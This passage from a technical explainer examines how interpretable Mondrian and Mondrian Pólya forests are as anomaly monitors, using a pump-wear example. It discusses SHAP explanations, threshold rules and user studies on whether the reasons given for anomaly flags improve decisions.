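Despite its drawbacks, a posterior over trees gives a reviewer trees whose cuts reflect the labels. If most of these trees cut on vibration, vibration probably helps to predict wear. But standard versions of these models cut the whole space, as ordinary decision trees do, so they can't replace the data boxes for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

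### Why the cuts don't explain the label

The program chooses the cuts in a Mondrian tree at random. The path an input takes through the tree would look like a set of reasons if printed, such as temperature above 61 °C, humidity below 40% and vibration above 3 mm/s, but humidity can appear in the list even if it has nothing to do with wear. Growing the tree again would produce a different list.

The paths are also long. The 2016 regression paper puts the average depth of the earlier classification trees at two to three times log₂ N, where N is the number of training points. That appears too high, since the measurements in the 2014 paper range from 1.1 times log₂ N on the DNA sequences to 1.7 times on the letters. For the pump's 2,000 readings, even the 2014 figures imply paths of about 12 to 19 cuts, or well over 1,000 cuts across a forest of 100 trees. The paths would be longer without pausing.

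If the forest supplies the label, explaining that label requires another method. Scillitoe and colleagues used SHAP values, which give each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. They modified TreeSHAP, a program that calculates these values exactly for ordinary trees, to work with a Mondrian forest.

They computed SHAP values for two points in the channel flow described earlier. Near the lower wall, one feature lowered the predicted value and another raised it, and all the SHAP values summed to only 0.03. In the middle of the channel, the prediction was well below average, mainly because of a feature based on the distance to the wall.

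The SHAP values explain the prediction but not its uncertainty. To explain the uncertainty, the researchers plotted the training data along the features with the largest SHAP values and found that the mid-channel point was outside the smaller training set.

This procedure worked for that point, but it could miss the reason for a flag. A feature that hardly affects the prediction has a small SHAP value, so it might never be plotted, even if its value is far outside the training range. Each feature's share of η would show this directly. An engineer could also calculate SHAP values for the uncertainty, since SHAP can divide any number a model produces among the features.

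When the forest only monitors another classifier, its explanation covers only why the input is unfamiliar. The classifier may have labelled the 130 °C reading "worn" because of its vibration, while the forest flagged it because of its temperature. The display should keep these two explanations separate, or the technician may mistake the reason for the flag for the reason for the label. If the monitor runs on a neural network's learned features, the shares are just as exact, but they refer to features the technician can't check.

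### What "interpretable" means for Mondrian Pólya forests

Dickens and colleagues put the word "interpretable" in their title, and one of their requirements is that a user should be able to understand why the system flags a point. For this, they provide the probability score described earlier and a rule for setting a threshold on it. A point is an "ε-anomaly" in a tree if its leaf has a probability of at most ε. It is an "(ε, φ)-anomaly" if this holds in at least a fraction φ of the trees. With ε = 0.001 and φ = 0.8, for example, the system flags a reading if its leaf has a probability of 0.1% or less in at least 80 trees out of 100.

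This rule describes how unusual a reading is but doesn't identify the sensor responsible. The paper's main text contains no explanations of flags by individual feature and no test with users.

Even the probability is easy to misread. The experiments allowed trees up to ten levels deep, and a full tree of that depth has 1,024 leaves. The average leaf in such a tree has a probability of about 0.1%, so an ordinary reading could fall below the threshold in the example. Because a leaf's probability depends on how finely the tree divides the space, 0.1% doesn't mean that only one ordinary reading in 1,000 would look as strange. The conformal p-values in the previous section do mean approximately that.

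Other detectors come closer to giving a reason for a flag. *Explainable Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Random Forest* (2025) uses the partitions of a random forest to estimate how much each feature contributed to each anomaly. This is the same kind of explanation as the shares of η, although its distances come from a different kind of forest.

### Whether the reasons help people

Nobody appears to have tested whether people make better decisions when they see the reason for a Mondrian forest's flag. Studies of similar explanations suggest that people like them, but there is little evidence that the explanations improve decisions.

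*PARs* (2023) asked 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection at work, for tasks such as equipment maintenance and network security, to rank six forms of explanation, assuming all six were accurate. The paper's own method, which gives short rules about suspicious feature values, had the best average rank, 1.4, and 24 of the 30 put it first. Another rule-based method averaged 2.3, and SHAP averaged 4.1. These rankings favour a sentence such as "temperature is above 90 °C, the highest value in training" over a chart of contributions, but the study measured preference, not performance.

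*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) describes experts at a car manufacturer who also liked explanations of unusual warranty claims. They used a display of the most important features to decide which claims to inspect further, and were satisfied with it after about a day of getting used to it. Each claim had 1,000 features, but the top one to three were enough to explain the anomaly in over 85% of claims.

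Short explanations matter because people can overlook a real fault in a long list. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) points out that the system misses an anomaly if either the detector or the analyst misses it. If a monitor flags 80% of faults and technicians recognise 75% of those, the system catches only 60%. The paper proposes showing one feature at a time, in order, until the analyst can decide. With a Mondrian forest, it is natural to order the features by their contributions.

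*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested explanations that identified unusual feature values behind large forecasting errors, which is close to what a Mondrian forest would report. The explanations helped users understand the errors but didn't affect their trust in the model, their view of its performance or their support for deploying it. The paper suggests letting the model abstain when a feature value is too unusual.

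The most relevant evidence on decisions comes from medicine. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed eight doctors a mock-up of a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. For X-rays that looked like those of children, some alerts warned that the image differed from the training data. All four doctors who weren't radiologists wanted such alerts in future, but only one of the four radiologists did. Several participants disregarded the system's suggestion in response, which may be appropriate for an unfamiliar image. One doctor called the alert "more of a nuisance than anything". A longer version of the alert, with typical training images, was generally unhelpful.

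A follow-up with 33 radiologists measured accuracy, but only for alerts about very high or very low confidence, which had no significant effect. The images may have been too easy, since participants were already right about seven of the eight relevant ones, on average, before seeing the system's suggestion. Radensky and colleagues also cite an experiment by Suresh and others in which information about the training data didn't make people more accurate on abnormal images, but made them less likely to follow incorrect recommendations.

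The pump team can run its own test by showing technicians the reason for a random half of the alarms and recording whether they find the right fault and how long they take. If technicians normally find the right fault 70% of the time and the reasons raise this to 80%, the team needs about 300 real faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller team could stage faults, or measure only the time taken, which may require fewer alarms.
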